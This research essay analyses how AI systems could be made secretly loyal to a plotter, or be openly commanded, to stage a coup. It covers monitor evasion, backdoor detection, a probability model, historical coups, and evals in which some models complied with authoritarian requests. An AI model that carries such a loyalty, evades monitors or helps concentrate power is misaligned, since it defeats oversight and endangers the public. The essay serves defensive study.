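If this continues, an executive will have fewer people inside the company to hide from. At first, his colleagues will still be there but will see less, so he can hide his purpose more easily. Later, he might be able to give the order openly to AI systems, because no colleagues would be left to hear it.

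An executive who replaces his engineers with AI may still face opposition from the AI. In Kastner's story, the biggest obstacle is a set of automated monitors that alert human staff to anything suspicious. Good monitors could preserve some of the protection the engineers provided, if the executive can't switch them off alone. The models doing the work might also refuse to help.

Even if a company automates its workforce, people outside it can still object. The army will inspect what it buys, and rival companies may demand to examine the leading company's models. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that he thought just two capable companies could provide much of the protection, because their AI systems could check each other for secret loyalties.

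He also expected an automated army to use hundreds of specialised systems. A plotter would have to influence them all through the AI that helped design them, and outside contractors reviewing the designs might notice flaws. These contractors don't take orders from the executive, so he still has to hide the AI's loyalty from them even if he is the only human left in the company.

A president can use automation to replace the people who would object. When civil servants resign in protest, somebody usually has to take over their work, but in Forethought's government scenario the president gives it to AI. Strikes would have less force for the same reason. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about institutions meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. If loyal AI did a commission's work, the president could openly give it orders that officials would have refused.

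Like Reeves, a chief executive can use an AI that is openly loyal inside the company to create one that is secretly loyal to him outside it. In Forethought's company scenario, an AI project replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to also refuse unethical instructions, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The chief executive can then tell the system to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Davidson and colleagues point out that this may not be illegal, so the system would comply. So far, nobody has lied to the board about whom the internal AI obeys. The deception starts when the company gives the next model to an army or a government that thinks it is getting an honest one.

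To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want AI systems used for research to refuse to insert secret loyalties, even where the law allows it. They also want companies to log and review how staff use these systems, and to keep separate human teams in charge of different stages of development even once AI could run them all. Each of these measures might slow the company down a little, and a chief executive could cite that as a reason to oppose them. A board would find it easiest to insist on them while the company still has engineers who can read the instructions and object.

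## What secrecy costs, and a worked comparison of the two routes

A chief executive who could make an army's AI secretly loyal to him might still decide against it. He would have to rely on an AI he couldn't openly test, and the evidence against him would survive as long as anyone kept a copy of it. Someone who can get what they want by giving orders openly avoids most of these problems.

### Evidence that lasts

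A human spy can hide a secret loyalty by burning letters and saying nothing, but an AI's loyalty is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can examine them for that loyalty, including with methods invented after the plotter planted it.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have welfare. Preventing coups wasn't one of them, but the promise means that a plotter at Anthropic can no longer assume an old model will disappear.

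The promise doesn't entitle outsiders to test the stored models, and a copy is useful as evidence only if it matches the model customers used. Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and keeping the fingerprint in several safe places. People could then check whether anyone had altered the weights since, though this wouldn't reveal a loyalty that was already there when training ended.

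New tests can find hidden behaviors that older ones would probably miss. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. An earlier scanner looks for backdoors by letting a model write freely and checking the text for traces of the trigger. Only one of 512 passages related to the backdoor, but the new method made that passage stand out by comparing the model with another one.

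A backdoor like this is much simpler than a secret loyalty. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the earlier Microsoft scanner mainly finds fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. A model that judges for itself when to act might escape both methods.

Even if a model's weights don't reveal a secret loyalty, the company's records might. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the training data, the training code and its change history. Planting a loyalty may take unusual techniques, which auditors could spot much more easily with the full records. In a research note for Forethought in January 2026, Davidson wrote that he suspected leading companies audited their finished models but didn't keep tamper-proof records of everything that went into them. He thought they would probably keep such records by the time a secret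 loyalty could be catastrophic.

In the same note, Davidson thought that behavioural tests alone could probably catch a secret loyalty at the time. But according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train loyalties that evade such tests into models that anyone can download. Both could be right if narrow loyalties are easy to hide and broad ones are not. In that case, the loyalties most useful to a plotter would also be harder to hide.

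### The price of being caught

Anyone who discovers a secret loyalty will have reason to suspect the person it benefits. If a defence ministry found that its drones favoured the chief executive of the company that made them, he could say it was an accident. Models do develop odd biases, and a famous executive appears often in their training data. The ministry might believe this about a slight bias in his favour, but probably not about a loyalty that seemed designed to get past inspectors.

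If a president openly asks for robots that obey him and loses in court, he is still president and can try again. A chief executive caught secretly making an AI loyal to himself would probably lose his job and might go to prison.

A plotter could lose their career and freedom, so the threat of punishment can deter them. It can't prevent accidental misalignment, which comes from the training process. The threat may currently be weaker than it should be, because planting a secret loyalty isn't clearly illegal. It also works less well against a foreign state, which can recruit another agent if it loses one inside a company.

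### Loyalties that go wrong

Suppose the chief executive wants the ministry's drones to be loyal to him personally. The training might instead make them loyal to whoever runs the company, so if the board dismissed him a month before the coup, they would be loyal to his successor. Or they might learn to favour powerful businessmen in general, which somebody would be more likely to notice.

Models sometimes learn more than their trainers intended. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models also began to endorse violence and say that AI should enslave humans. But defenders can't count on such side effects, because the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built worked as intended and didn't spread into other behaviour.

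A broad loyalty is probably harder to teach than a simple backdoor. Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that it would need more training data, because the model has to pursue a goal in unfamiliar situations. The more data a plotter has to slip in, the more likely a filter is to catch some of it. Kwon is cautious about this argument because, in an experiment called Phantom Transfer, models learned to favour the United Kingdom from data that no longer contained any obvious reference to it. But naming the UK as a favourite country is very different from scheming on its behalf.

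A secret loyalty that works at first may not last, because companies keep training their models after release. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a specialised method that did better in tests and doesn't require knowing the trigger. Defenders could therefore remove the loyalty without learning it existed, and the plotter might not find out until the coup.

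The plotter could test the model's loyalty, but tests leave records, and a test that shows the plotter that the model is loyal could also show someone else. Davidson and colleagues compare this to a traditional coup, in which the plotters must work out which soldiers would support them. A president with openly obedient robots also needs to know whether they would follow an illegal order, but he can ask many questions about his own army before anyone becomes suspicious.

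### How the AI knows its master

To obey the chief executive on the day of the coup, the drones need a way to recognise him, which might be a password, a fact only he would know or his writing style. Someone else could steal or imitate any of these, so investigators could test the AI by impersonating him. They could then impersonate everyone else who might have planted a secret loyalty.

An obviously fake scenario probably wouldn't work, because a competent plotter would have expected it. Investigators would need a convincing one, which is difficult to create for models that are good at detecting tests. The plotter also has to decide how much evidence the AI should require. Investigators or thieves can fool an AI that accepts weak evidence, but if it demands strong evidence, the chief executive may not be able to prove who he is when the army has cut off his communications.

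A secretly loyal AI that acts for a president without waiting for a signal has to decide what his interests are. It could do what he last said he wanted, or what it thinks would be best for him. If he wanted a coup, secretly loyal drones might still not start one because they concluded that he would probably go to prison. A president who commands his drones openly can correct this with another order.

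### Whether the AI might betray its maker

On AXRP, Filan suggested a more alarming risk of secrecy, which is that an AI able to hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding its goals from the company that built it. If the company's executives used it to seize power, it might keep that power for itself. Filan called this argument his "hopium" because it gave him some hope that they wouldn't try.

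Davidson wasn't convinced, because an AI that can deceive its maker isn't necessarily inclined to, and the company might have good evidence about this from studying the model's internal workings throughout training. He also doubted that the AI would need to be able to fool the company. It might pass outside auditors' tests because they were weaker, and the company's tests because the company had trained it to pass them. It could still fail a harder test that the company had held back.

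For similar reasons, Davidson expects planted loyalties to become possible before AIs can scheme successfully on their own. An AI with its own secret goals would have to, without help, understand its situation and work out how to pass every test, whereas a plotter could have a million very capable AIs work this out beforehand and train the model accordingly.

Filan then suggested that the risk of failure might deter a plotter. If the head of an AI company is 95 per cent sure that the AI is really loyal, there is still a 1 in 20 chance that the coup will hasten an AI takeover, which seems a bad gamble for someone whose life is already comfortable. Davidson replied that the company would have accepted some such risk, perhaps 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent, when it decided to release the model. Planting a loyalty might make the model better at deception, but he didn't see why it would turn the model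 against the company.

Filan's best point was that the plotter must also spread the AI more widely and give it more power than they otherwise would. Davidson agreed, though he hadn't thought of this before. A plotter would want to get their AI into the army before a rival company supplied half of the army's AI, and a company too worried about misalignment to do that would have to give up the coup. But Davidson expected companies to push their AI into everything anyway. Filan conceded that if they did, a plotter who deployed 20 per cent more AI probably wouldn't add much to the risk.

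The fear of betrayal mostly deters cautious people. Someone who wanted power badly enough might accept a 90 per cent chance of an AI takeover for a 10 per cent chance of ruling through a loyal superintelligence.

Open control doesn't remove the danger of being betrayed by the AI either. Davidson pointed out that a president could give a robot army to an AI that only seemed loyal, stage a successful coup and then lose the country to the AI. But the president could have asked many experts to examine the AI first. The chief executive can't ask an outside auditor to check the drones' loyalty, because it has to stay secret.

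### The two routes in numbers

A simple calculation can show when these costs outweigh the benefits of secrecy. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are invented.

For a plotter who uses open control, the chance of success is

a × ∏(1 − r_i)

where a is the chance that the plotter can command the AI at all, and r_i is the chance that blocker number i stops the plan. The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the blockers are multiplied together, because the plotter has to get past every one of them.

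For a plotter who uses a secret loyalty, it is

k × b × (1 − d)^n

where k is the chance that the loyalty works when the plotter needs it, b is the chance that the AI doesn't betray them, and d is the chance that somebody detects the loyalty in any one year. The plotter has to keep it hidden for n years.

Suppose k is 0.7, b is 0.9 and the loyalty has to stay hidden for five years. If d is 0.1, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9^5, or about 0.37. If d is 0.3, it falls to about 0.11.

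| Plotter | Open control | Secret loyalty, d = 0.1 | Secret loyalty, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler with full command and three blockers, each with a 20 per cent chance of stopping the plan | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Executive with full command of the company's AI and five blockers, each with a 50 per cent chance | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Employee with no command | 0 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The ruler does better with open control, while the executive and the employee do better with a secretly loyal AI. An executive whose plan depended on the army's drones would be in the employee's position, because he can't command them.

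A secret loyalty gives the better chance whenever

k × b × (1 − d)^n > a × ∏(1 − r_i)

With these numbers, the ruler should prefer a secretly loyal AI only if the yearly chance of detection is below about 4 per cent. For the executive, the limit is about 45 per cent. The employee has no chance of taking power openly, so any chance of taking it secretly is an improvement.

How long the loyalty must stay hidden matters as much as the detection rate. With a 10 per cent chance of detection each year, the ruler would do slightly better with a secret loyalty than with open control if he had to hide it for one year, but not if he had to hide it for two. Even if nobody could detect it, the loyalty would succeed only 63 per cent of the time, because it might not work or the AI might betray him.

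These are only chances of success, and a plotter will also care about what happens if they fail. Let success be worth 1 to the plotter and let exposure cost them L. The value of trying a secret loyalty is then

k × b × (1 − d)^n − L × (1 − (1 − d)^n)

When d is 0.1, this is about 0.37 − 0.41L, so the attempt looks worthwhile unless exposure would be nearly as bad as success would be good. If better detection raises d to 0.3, it becomes about 0.11 − 0.83L, and a much smaller penalty, about an eighth as large as the prize, is enough to deter the plotter.

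Trying to take open control and failing has consequences too. The ruler may only lose a court case, which makes open control even more attractive. The executive would almost certainly fail and might be ruined, so if a secret loyalty is also too risky, he may do nothing.

### How far to trust the numbers

The formula for open control treats the blockers as independent, but soldiers and officials watch what others do before deciding whether to refuse. If the executive's five blockers either all refused or all complied, his chance in the open would be 50 per cent instead of 3 per cent, and higher than his chance with a secret loyalty. His actual chance in the open is presumably somewhere between those two figures.

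The executive might also do well by lying. If a good cover story cut each blocker's chance of stopping him from 50 per cent to 20 per cent, the open route would succeed about 33 per cent of the time. That is almost as good as the secret loyalty's 37 per cent, and he wouldn't have to tamper with the AI.

The formula for a secret loyalty assumes that nobody resists once the plotter reveals it. But people might still disable the drones or refuse to work for the new government. If two such blockers remained, each with a 20 per cent chance of stopping the coup, its chance of success would fall from 37 per cent to 24 per cent.

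It also assumes that detection is equally likely every year. If tests improve, an old model becomes more dangerous to the plotter over time. If the yearly chance of detection rises from 5 per cent to 10, 20, 30 and finally 40, the plotter's chance of success is about 18 per cent.

The risk of betrayal should arguably count against both routes, since a ruler's openly loyal robots might also have goals of their own. If they have the same 10 per cent chance of betraying him, his 51 per cent falls to 46.

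The least certain input is probably k. A value of 0.7 seems generous for an army with hundreds of different AI systems, and it can't really be the same for everyone. A junior engineer is far less likely than a chief executive to plant a loyalty that works. If the engineer's k were 0.1, secrecy would still be their better route, but their chance of success would be only about 5 per cent.

The employee's preference for secrecy doesn't depend on the invented numbers, because someone who can't command the AI has no open control to give up. The executive's preference does depend on them, and it can reverse if the blockers tend to give way together.

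### What defenders can change

Defenders can try to change each term in the two formulas. Davidson and colleagues recommend most of the measures below, though not the delay or the criminal penalty.

| Term | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|
| **a**, command of the AI | Arrange military command so that no one person can order enough AI systems to stage a coup. |
| **r_i**, the blockers | Train AI to refuse illegal orders, and require several senior people to approve large operations. |
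| **k**, a loyalty that works | Have several people review all the code used in training, and control access to the weights. |
| **d**, yearly detection | Give auditors the model's internals and training data, and keep old weights and records. |
| **n**, years in hiding | Wait before giving a new model control of weapons, and go on testing it. |
| **L**, the cost of exposure | Make it a crime to plant a secret loyalty. |

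The table leaves out b, the chance that the AI doesn't betray the plotter. Less trustworthy AI might frighten some plotters, but it would also endanger everyone else.

Some of these measures are weaker than they look. Davidson and colleagues say that reviewing an AI's actions afterwards helps only if a plotter needs many bad actions from it, and in an army one might be enough. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that good monitoring while the AI runs could limit a secretly loyal AI to subtle, low-stakes actions, but a plotter with access to training might compromise the monitor too. It recommends that governments get their testing tools from someone other than the company whose AI they are testing, and that companies restrict access to training even for executives.

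Auditors also have to keep the plotter from accessing their tests. Davidson noted on AXRP that if the people who train a model could read the auditors' code, they could teach the model to pass without needing accomplices among the auditors.

### Advantages over accidental misalignment

Secret loyalties are arguably easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. If defenders have as much skill and computing power as the plotter, they can plant loyalties in their own models and learn what traces this leaves. They also know roughly what to look for. One rough count from May 2026 gives about 25 high-priority principals, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of rival states, and between 500 and 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training.

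Kwon agrees that defenders can list the likely principals, but warns that checking each one takes a lot of work. Testers can check a suspected trigger with a single input, but to find out whether a model is loyal to a particular government, they have to examine its behaviour in many situations and separate favouritism from chance. If the loyalty appears only after a password, they may find no sign of it.

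Defenders might also catch the plotter before they detect the secretly loyal model. A plotter who needs AI systems to do the technical research has to tell them what he or she wants, probably in ordinary language. A company can monitor those messages more easily than it can monitor the AI's own work. Monitoring won't catch the most worrying plotter, a chief executive with a private model that keeps no records.

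Having rival companies' models check one another also works better against secret loyalties than against accidental misalignment, which might affect all the models at once. Models from different companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person. But this protection disappears if one company gets far ahead of the rest, or if the others use its AI to build their own. Phantom Transfer reports that a liking for the UK passed from one company's model to another's, so a secret loyalty might spread the same way.

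A plotter who is caught can be dismissed or prosecuted, which makes a second attempt much harder, whereas a company that finds one accidentally misaligned model may well train another.

The plotter's ability to learn counts against all of these advantages. A plotter who knows about a new test can keep adjusting the model until it passes, whereas an accidental flaw doesn't change in response to a test. Companies therefore have a reason to keep some details of their audits secret, even from their own senior staff.

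## Coups that failed or succeeded on whether people obeyed

Someone seizing power might need a secretly loyal AI because people could refuse to help if the attempt were open. Past coups are the best evidence of whether people would refuse, and they are mixed. Soldiers have abandoned coups that were going well, but they have also joined coups they disliked because they expected everyone else to join.

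### Why soldiers watch one another

To explain why some coups succeed and others fail, Naunihal Singh compiled a list of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 for *Seizing power* (2014) and spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups. According to Orbach's review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers' sake. Earlier writers had treated a coup as a small battle, which the better fighters win, or as a kind of election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

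Singh concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. A simpler example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where most drivers don't mind which side it is as long as everyone else chooses the same one.

A little algebra shows how this can lead an officer to join a coup they oppose. Let p be the chance, in the officer's opinion, that the coup will succeed. Let s be the cost of ending up on the losing side and c the extra cost of helping a coup they dislike. Joining has an expected cost of (1 − p)s + c, and staying loyal has an expected cost of ps. The officer does better by joining when

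p > 1/2 + c/(2s)

If s is 10 and c is 2, the officer joins once they think the coup has more than a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. The numbers are invented, but they show why rumours matter. A false report that raises p from 50 to 70 per cent makes the officer join, even though their opinion of the government hasn't changed. Other officers see them join and raise their own estimates.

This is why plotters hurry to capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. On AXRP, Davidson described another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders together and tell them that everyone present supports the coup. If nobody objects, each commander may conclude that the others had already agreed.

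A minority can therefore defeat a majority. Davidson imagined a plotter with a tenth of the army against a much larger group of soldiers who prefer the government. The larger group would win a fight, but its members don't know how many of them there are, and asking around is dangerous when the plotters may soon be in charge. Davidson and colleagues note that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because these could keep other forces from intervening.

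Orbach, a historian, finds the theory useful but thinks Singh was wrong to dismiss ideology and the influence of civilians. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers and more than a thousand soldiers under their command occupied much of central Tokyo and assassinated several leaders. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. But the emperor ordered the army to suppress the rebellion, and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals didn't act. Even officers who sympathised with the rebels couldn't defy a man they considered divine, and the rebels' own soldiers began to desert.

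The formula can account for this objection. For an officer who thinks the emperor is divine, c is very large. If c is as large as s, the officer won't join even a coup that is certain to succeed.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By these definitions, 227 of the 457 attempts in the period (49.7 per cent) succeeded.

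The proportion has hardly changed since. *coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of the data, counts 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* dates those successes to between 1950 and 2024. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and say that substantial revisions to the data are coming. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that soldiers there fought forces loyal to the military government for several hours before the defence ministry said it had regained control.

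If about half of all coup attempts succeed, refusal seems a rather unreliable safeguard, though it does stop some. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia tried to take power and failed because he couldn't win enough support in the military. But refusal can also help a coup. In Madagascar in 2025, the government fell because soldiers stopped protecting it. Mostly peaceful protests turned into a coup attempt when troops joined the demonstrators. The coup succeeded when the commander of an elite unit claimed the interim presidency, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*.

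The success rate probably understates how often refusal prevents coups, because plotters who expect soldiers to refuse are unlikely to begin. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that nobody would stage a coup without some assurance of success, because failure can mean prison, exile or death. Coup attempts are also rare, with 491 in more than 12,000 country-years.

Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never became overt attempts, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes them, and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is about 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent if they count as failures. Nobody can count the officers who considered a coup but decided their colleagues would never go along with it.

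These figures are less informative about presidents who want more power, because Powell and Thyne exclude 52 self-coups on the grounds that the leader was already in office. Davidson argued on AXRP that mature democracies resist military coups well but have recently looked much less secure against executive coups, citing Hungary as a recent example. An officer who would never join a military coup might well keep obeying a president who was gradually carrying out an executive coup.

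### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and announced that he was too ill to govern. They included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the main security service. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the opposition from the Russian parliament building in Moscow.

In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, the plotters had much more power than Yeltsin but lost control of what people believed. Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were decrepit old generals and that soldiers were leaving them in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but the plotters lost confidence. They were almost certain that their troops would not obey, so they cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards. Powell and Thyne count it as a failure because Gorbachev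 was out of power for only three days.

The plotters' fear that soldiers would refuse was enough to stop the attack. They cancelled it before the troops had to choose, so we don't know how many would have refused. Yeltsin's supporters had good reason to exaggerate the desertions, and some units might have obeyed if the plotters had gone ahead.

### Seoul, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. Heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the measure, and Yoon's cabinet had to lift it within hours (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, Associated Press).

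The vote depended partly on the soldiers' restraint, because they could have kept the lawmakers out by shooting at them. But they had gone to the Assembly when ordered, so they had not refused outright. A soldier who holds back might think the order is wrong, might be waiting to see who wins or might just not know what to do. Some people still obeyed Yoon weeks after his impeachment, when he used presidential security forces to resist the officials who came to arrest him.

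The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, finding that his decree had no legal grounds and broke required procedures. In February 2026, a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and he appealed. In July, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included denying cabinet members their right to deliberate and using the security forces to resist arrest.

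On 19 November 2026, the Supreme Court held that martial law had been unconstitutional and illegal beyond doubt (최 2026, *대법 전합 "12·3 계엄, 헌법질서 위반...위헌·위법"*). The case concerned Han Duck-soo, Yoon's former prime minister. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the court treated Han's actions after the declaration as participation in the insurrection. He had pressed cabinet members to sign the decree and discussed how to blockade the Assembly and cut off power and water to media outlets. But the court didn't find him guilty over his earlier role in calling ministers together, and it ordered a retrial.

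In another case, an appeals court found on 4 December 2026 that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify declaring martial law, and sentenced him to 23 years. The judges said he believed he could use his authority as commander-in-chief "for political gains", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The plan could have worked even if the drone operators knew nothing about martial law, because the flights could pass for an ordinary military operation.

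### Berlin, July 1944

Operation Valkyrie was originally an emergency plan, approved by Hitler, for the German army at home to deal with internal unrest, such as an uprising by forced labourers. Officers who wanted to overthrow him then adapted it for a coup. On 20 July 1944, one of them, Claus von Stauffenberg, left a bomb in a meeting with Hitler. The conspirators used the plan to send troops to government buildings, telling them that Hitler was dead and that Nazi party leaders were trying to seize power.

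These orders came from an officer's usual headquarters and followed an official plan for a plausible emergency, so an officer who received them could help overthrow the government while believing he was defending it.

But the bomb hadn't killed Hitler. Early in the afternoon, when this was still uncertain, the conspirators influenced many officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the coup, as Orbach describes. But the conspirators failed to take the radio stations, and later that afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. Even supporters of the coup began to desert it. The commander of a battalion that had surrounded the government quarter in Berlin changed sides after speaking to Hitler by telephone.

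Singh's theory partly explains this, because each officer could see that the others were likely to give up. Orbach adds that both the conspirators and their opponents had assumed that German soldiers, many of whom admired Hitler, wouldn't follow the generals while he was alive. The conspirators kept claiming that the army supported them, but nobody believed this any more.

Soldiers who refuse to join a coup protect whoever is already in power, and in one case their loyalty saved a murderous dictator. AI trained to refuse every coup would also protect whoever is in power.

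### Hidden plans, deceived soldiers and hidden allegiance

The plotters in all three cases kept secrets, but of different kinds. A plotter can hide a plan from soldiers who follow orders. A plotter can also deceive soldiers about the reason for an order, and they may stop obeying when they learn the truth. A person with a hidden allegiance already knows whom they serve, so they have no reason to stop when everyone else finds out.

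| Case | Hidden plan | Deceived subordinates | Hidden allegiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moscow, 1991** | The plotters prepared the coup in secret. | They said that Gorbachev was ill. | Officials appeared to serve Gorbachev until they detained him. |
| **Seoul, 2024** | Yoon told some ministers shortly before his announcement, and others too late or not at all. | The drone flights were meant to create a false reason for martial law. | None was needed, because the soldiers openly served under the president. |
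| **Berlin, 1944** | The conspirators hid the coup inside an official plan. | Units thought they were stopping a seizure of power. | Stauffenberg and his allies held posts in Hitler's army while working to overthrow him. |

In the coups that involved a hidden allegiance, only a fairly small group held it, and most of the soldiers were deceived or just following orders. One reason the group was small is that every soldier who joins a conspiracy might report it. A secretly loyal AI could remove this limit, because a plotter could give the same hidden allegiance to a whole army of robots without recruiting them one at a time. If the troops around Berlin's government quarter had been secretly loyal to the conspirators, a phone call from Hitler wouldn't have made them leave.

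Yoon would have gained much more from open obedience. He already commanded the army, and robots that put his orders first could have kept the lawmakers out of the Assembly. He wouldn't have needed to give the robots a story about North Korea, although he might still have wanted one for the public and the courts.

It is less clear whether the Moscow plotters would have needed secretly loyal robots. They could have given orders to robots that obeyed the defence minister, and would have known in advance whether the attack on parliament would go ahead. But robots that obeyed the president would have obeyed Gorbachev, unless they accepted the claim that he was too ill to govern. In 1944, robots without secret loyalties would have obeyed Hitler, so the conspirators would have had to deceive them, hack them or make them secretly loyal beforehand.

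Singh's theory also suggests a disadvantage of secrecy. If everyone knows that a tenth of the army is robots that will obey the president, human officers will expect his orders to succeed, and more of them may go along. Secretly loyal robots can't influence their expectations until the officers learn of that loyalty. A president with both robots and human soldiers might therefore want to advertise the robots' loyalty.

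### What these cases leave uncertain

All three of these coups failed, and that is partly why they are famous. An official who obeys a successful coup is much less likely to have to explain it in court. Orbach also criticizes Singh's sample, pointing out that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and that starting in 1950 leaves out both the Tokyo rebellion and the plot against Hitler. The television broadcasts that Singh considered important may also matter less now. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a major station and announced that they had won, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

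People's motives in a coup are hard to establish, even when they survive to explain them. An officer who waited to see which side would win may later say he was protecting his men, and he may believe it. These motives matter for predicting how an AI would behave. If soldiers refuse mainly because they think an order is wrong, developers could try to train a model to make the same judgement, but if soldiers mainly fear being on the losing side, a model may have nothing comparable to fear.

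Soldiers can also change their minds during a coup, as the battalion commander in Berlin did. A robot given the Valkyrie orders would have needed a way to check whether Hitler was alive and a rule that let it stop if he was. Without these, it might have kept surrounding government buildings long after every human officer had given up.

People can still refuse to obey after a coup succeeds. Davidson mentioned on AXRP that a military government in Ghana eventually handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ran the country. A government that had replaced its workers and soldiers with AI would face much less pressure to give up power.

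Software might be a better safeguard than soldiers in one respect. If a model were trained to refuse illegal orders, its refusal wouldn't depend on expecting the rest of the army to refuse too. But an army of robots running the same model would probably all make the same decision, and if they obeyed, there might be no hesitant soldiers for lawmakers to get past.

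## Experiments on model refusals and on detecting planted loyalties

Soldiers may refuse to join a coup because they expect it to fail, but whether an AI model refuses depends mostly on how its developers trained it. If models reliably refused to help with coups, even a plotter with the authority to give them orders would need a way around the refusals. A secret loyalty would be one way, if people looking for it didn't find it.

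### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and aims to keep its other guidance consistent with it. One passage says that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, quotes the passage and considers this encouragement of conscientious objection the most striking part of the document.

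This rule would cover a chief executive's order to a model to help make its successor loyal to him. But somebody at the company controls the rule. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changing the document or who has to approve a change. A chief executive might be able to remove the passage before the company trained its next model, though outsiders would probably notice if it disappeared from the published version. Anthropic also admits that Claude might not always behave as the constitution intends.

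OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants many people to be able to use and shape AI, and opposes concentrating AI's benefits or control in a few hands. According to *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to people seeking power, OpenAI also states that its models should not erode civic participation. A coup would clearly do that, but it is harder to say whether a law that moved powers from a parliament to a president would erode participation.

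In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson (2026) argues that if AI is to refuse illegal orders, a lot depends on how somebody turns the law into rules the AI can apply. His hard cases include lawful orders that would concentrate power within a country. A president with a friendly supreme court could give many such orders, and a model that refused only illegal orders would carry them out.

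### Asking for help openly

Few researchers have tested whether models comply when someone openly asks for help seizing power. In the most direct test, *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments. Some requests came from imaginary officials who wanted to identify protest organisers or spread disinformation. Others came from imaginary AI companies that wanted to hide safety problems from inspectors or track down their critics. Other AI models scored the answers out of five, and Hall counted a score of four or more as resistance.

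Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of the direct requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. A plotter who only wants advice can therefore try several models until one complies. This doesn't work if the plotter needs an army's robots, because the army decides which model they use.

Refusals became less common when Hall made the purpose less obvious. In his hardest test, he asked for a routine change to software plainly written for an authoritarian purpose, and all five models complied almost every time. Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to a program that gave worse answers to people it identified as critics of a company, but refused to improve another program for identifying and disrupting dissidents.

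One of Hall's examples comes close to a request for a secret loyalty. He asked Gemini to build an AI system that would give executives honest answers and regular users manipulated ones, and Gemini complied. He did not need any hidden influence over Gemini to get this help.

These results suggest that a plotter could get a lot of help by dividing a plan into ordinary-looking tasks. Similarly, each officer who received the Valkyrie orders in 1944 saw only a plausible instruction. Hall thinks the models could not assess the systems they were working on, so newer ones may do better. He also relied on AI judges and had not yet checked their scores against human ones.

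Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* describes a later version of the test with 20 models, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91 per cent of the authoritarian requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. A model's refusal rate on these requests doesn't measure how it treats ordinary ones, so these results don't support the article's conclusion that training a model to refuse dictators also makes it refuse useful work.

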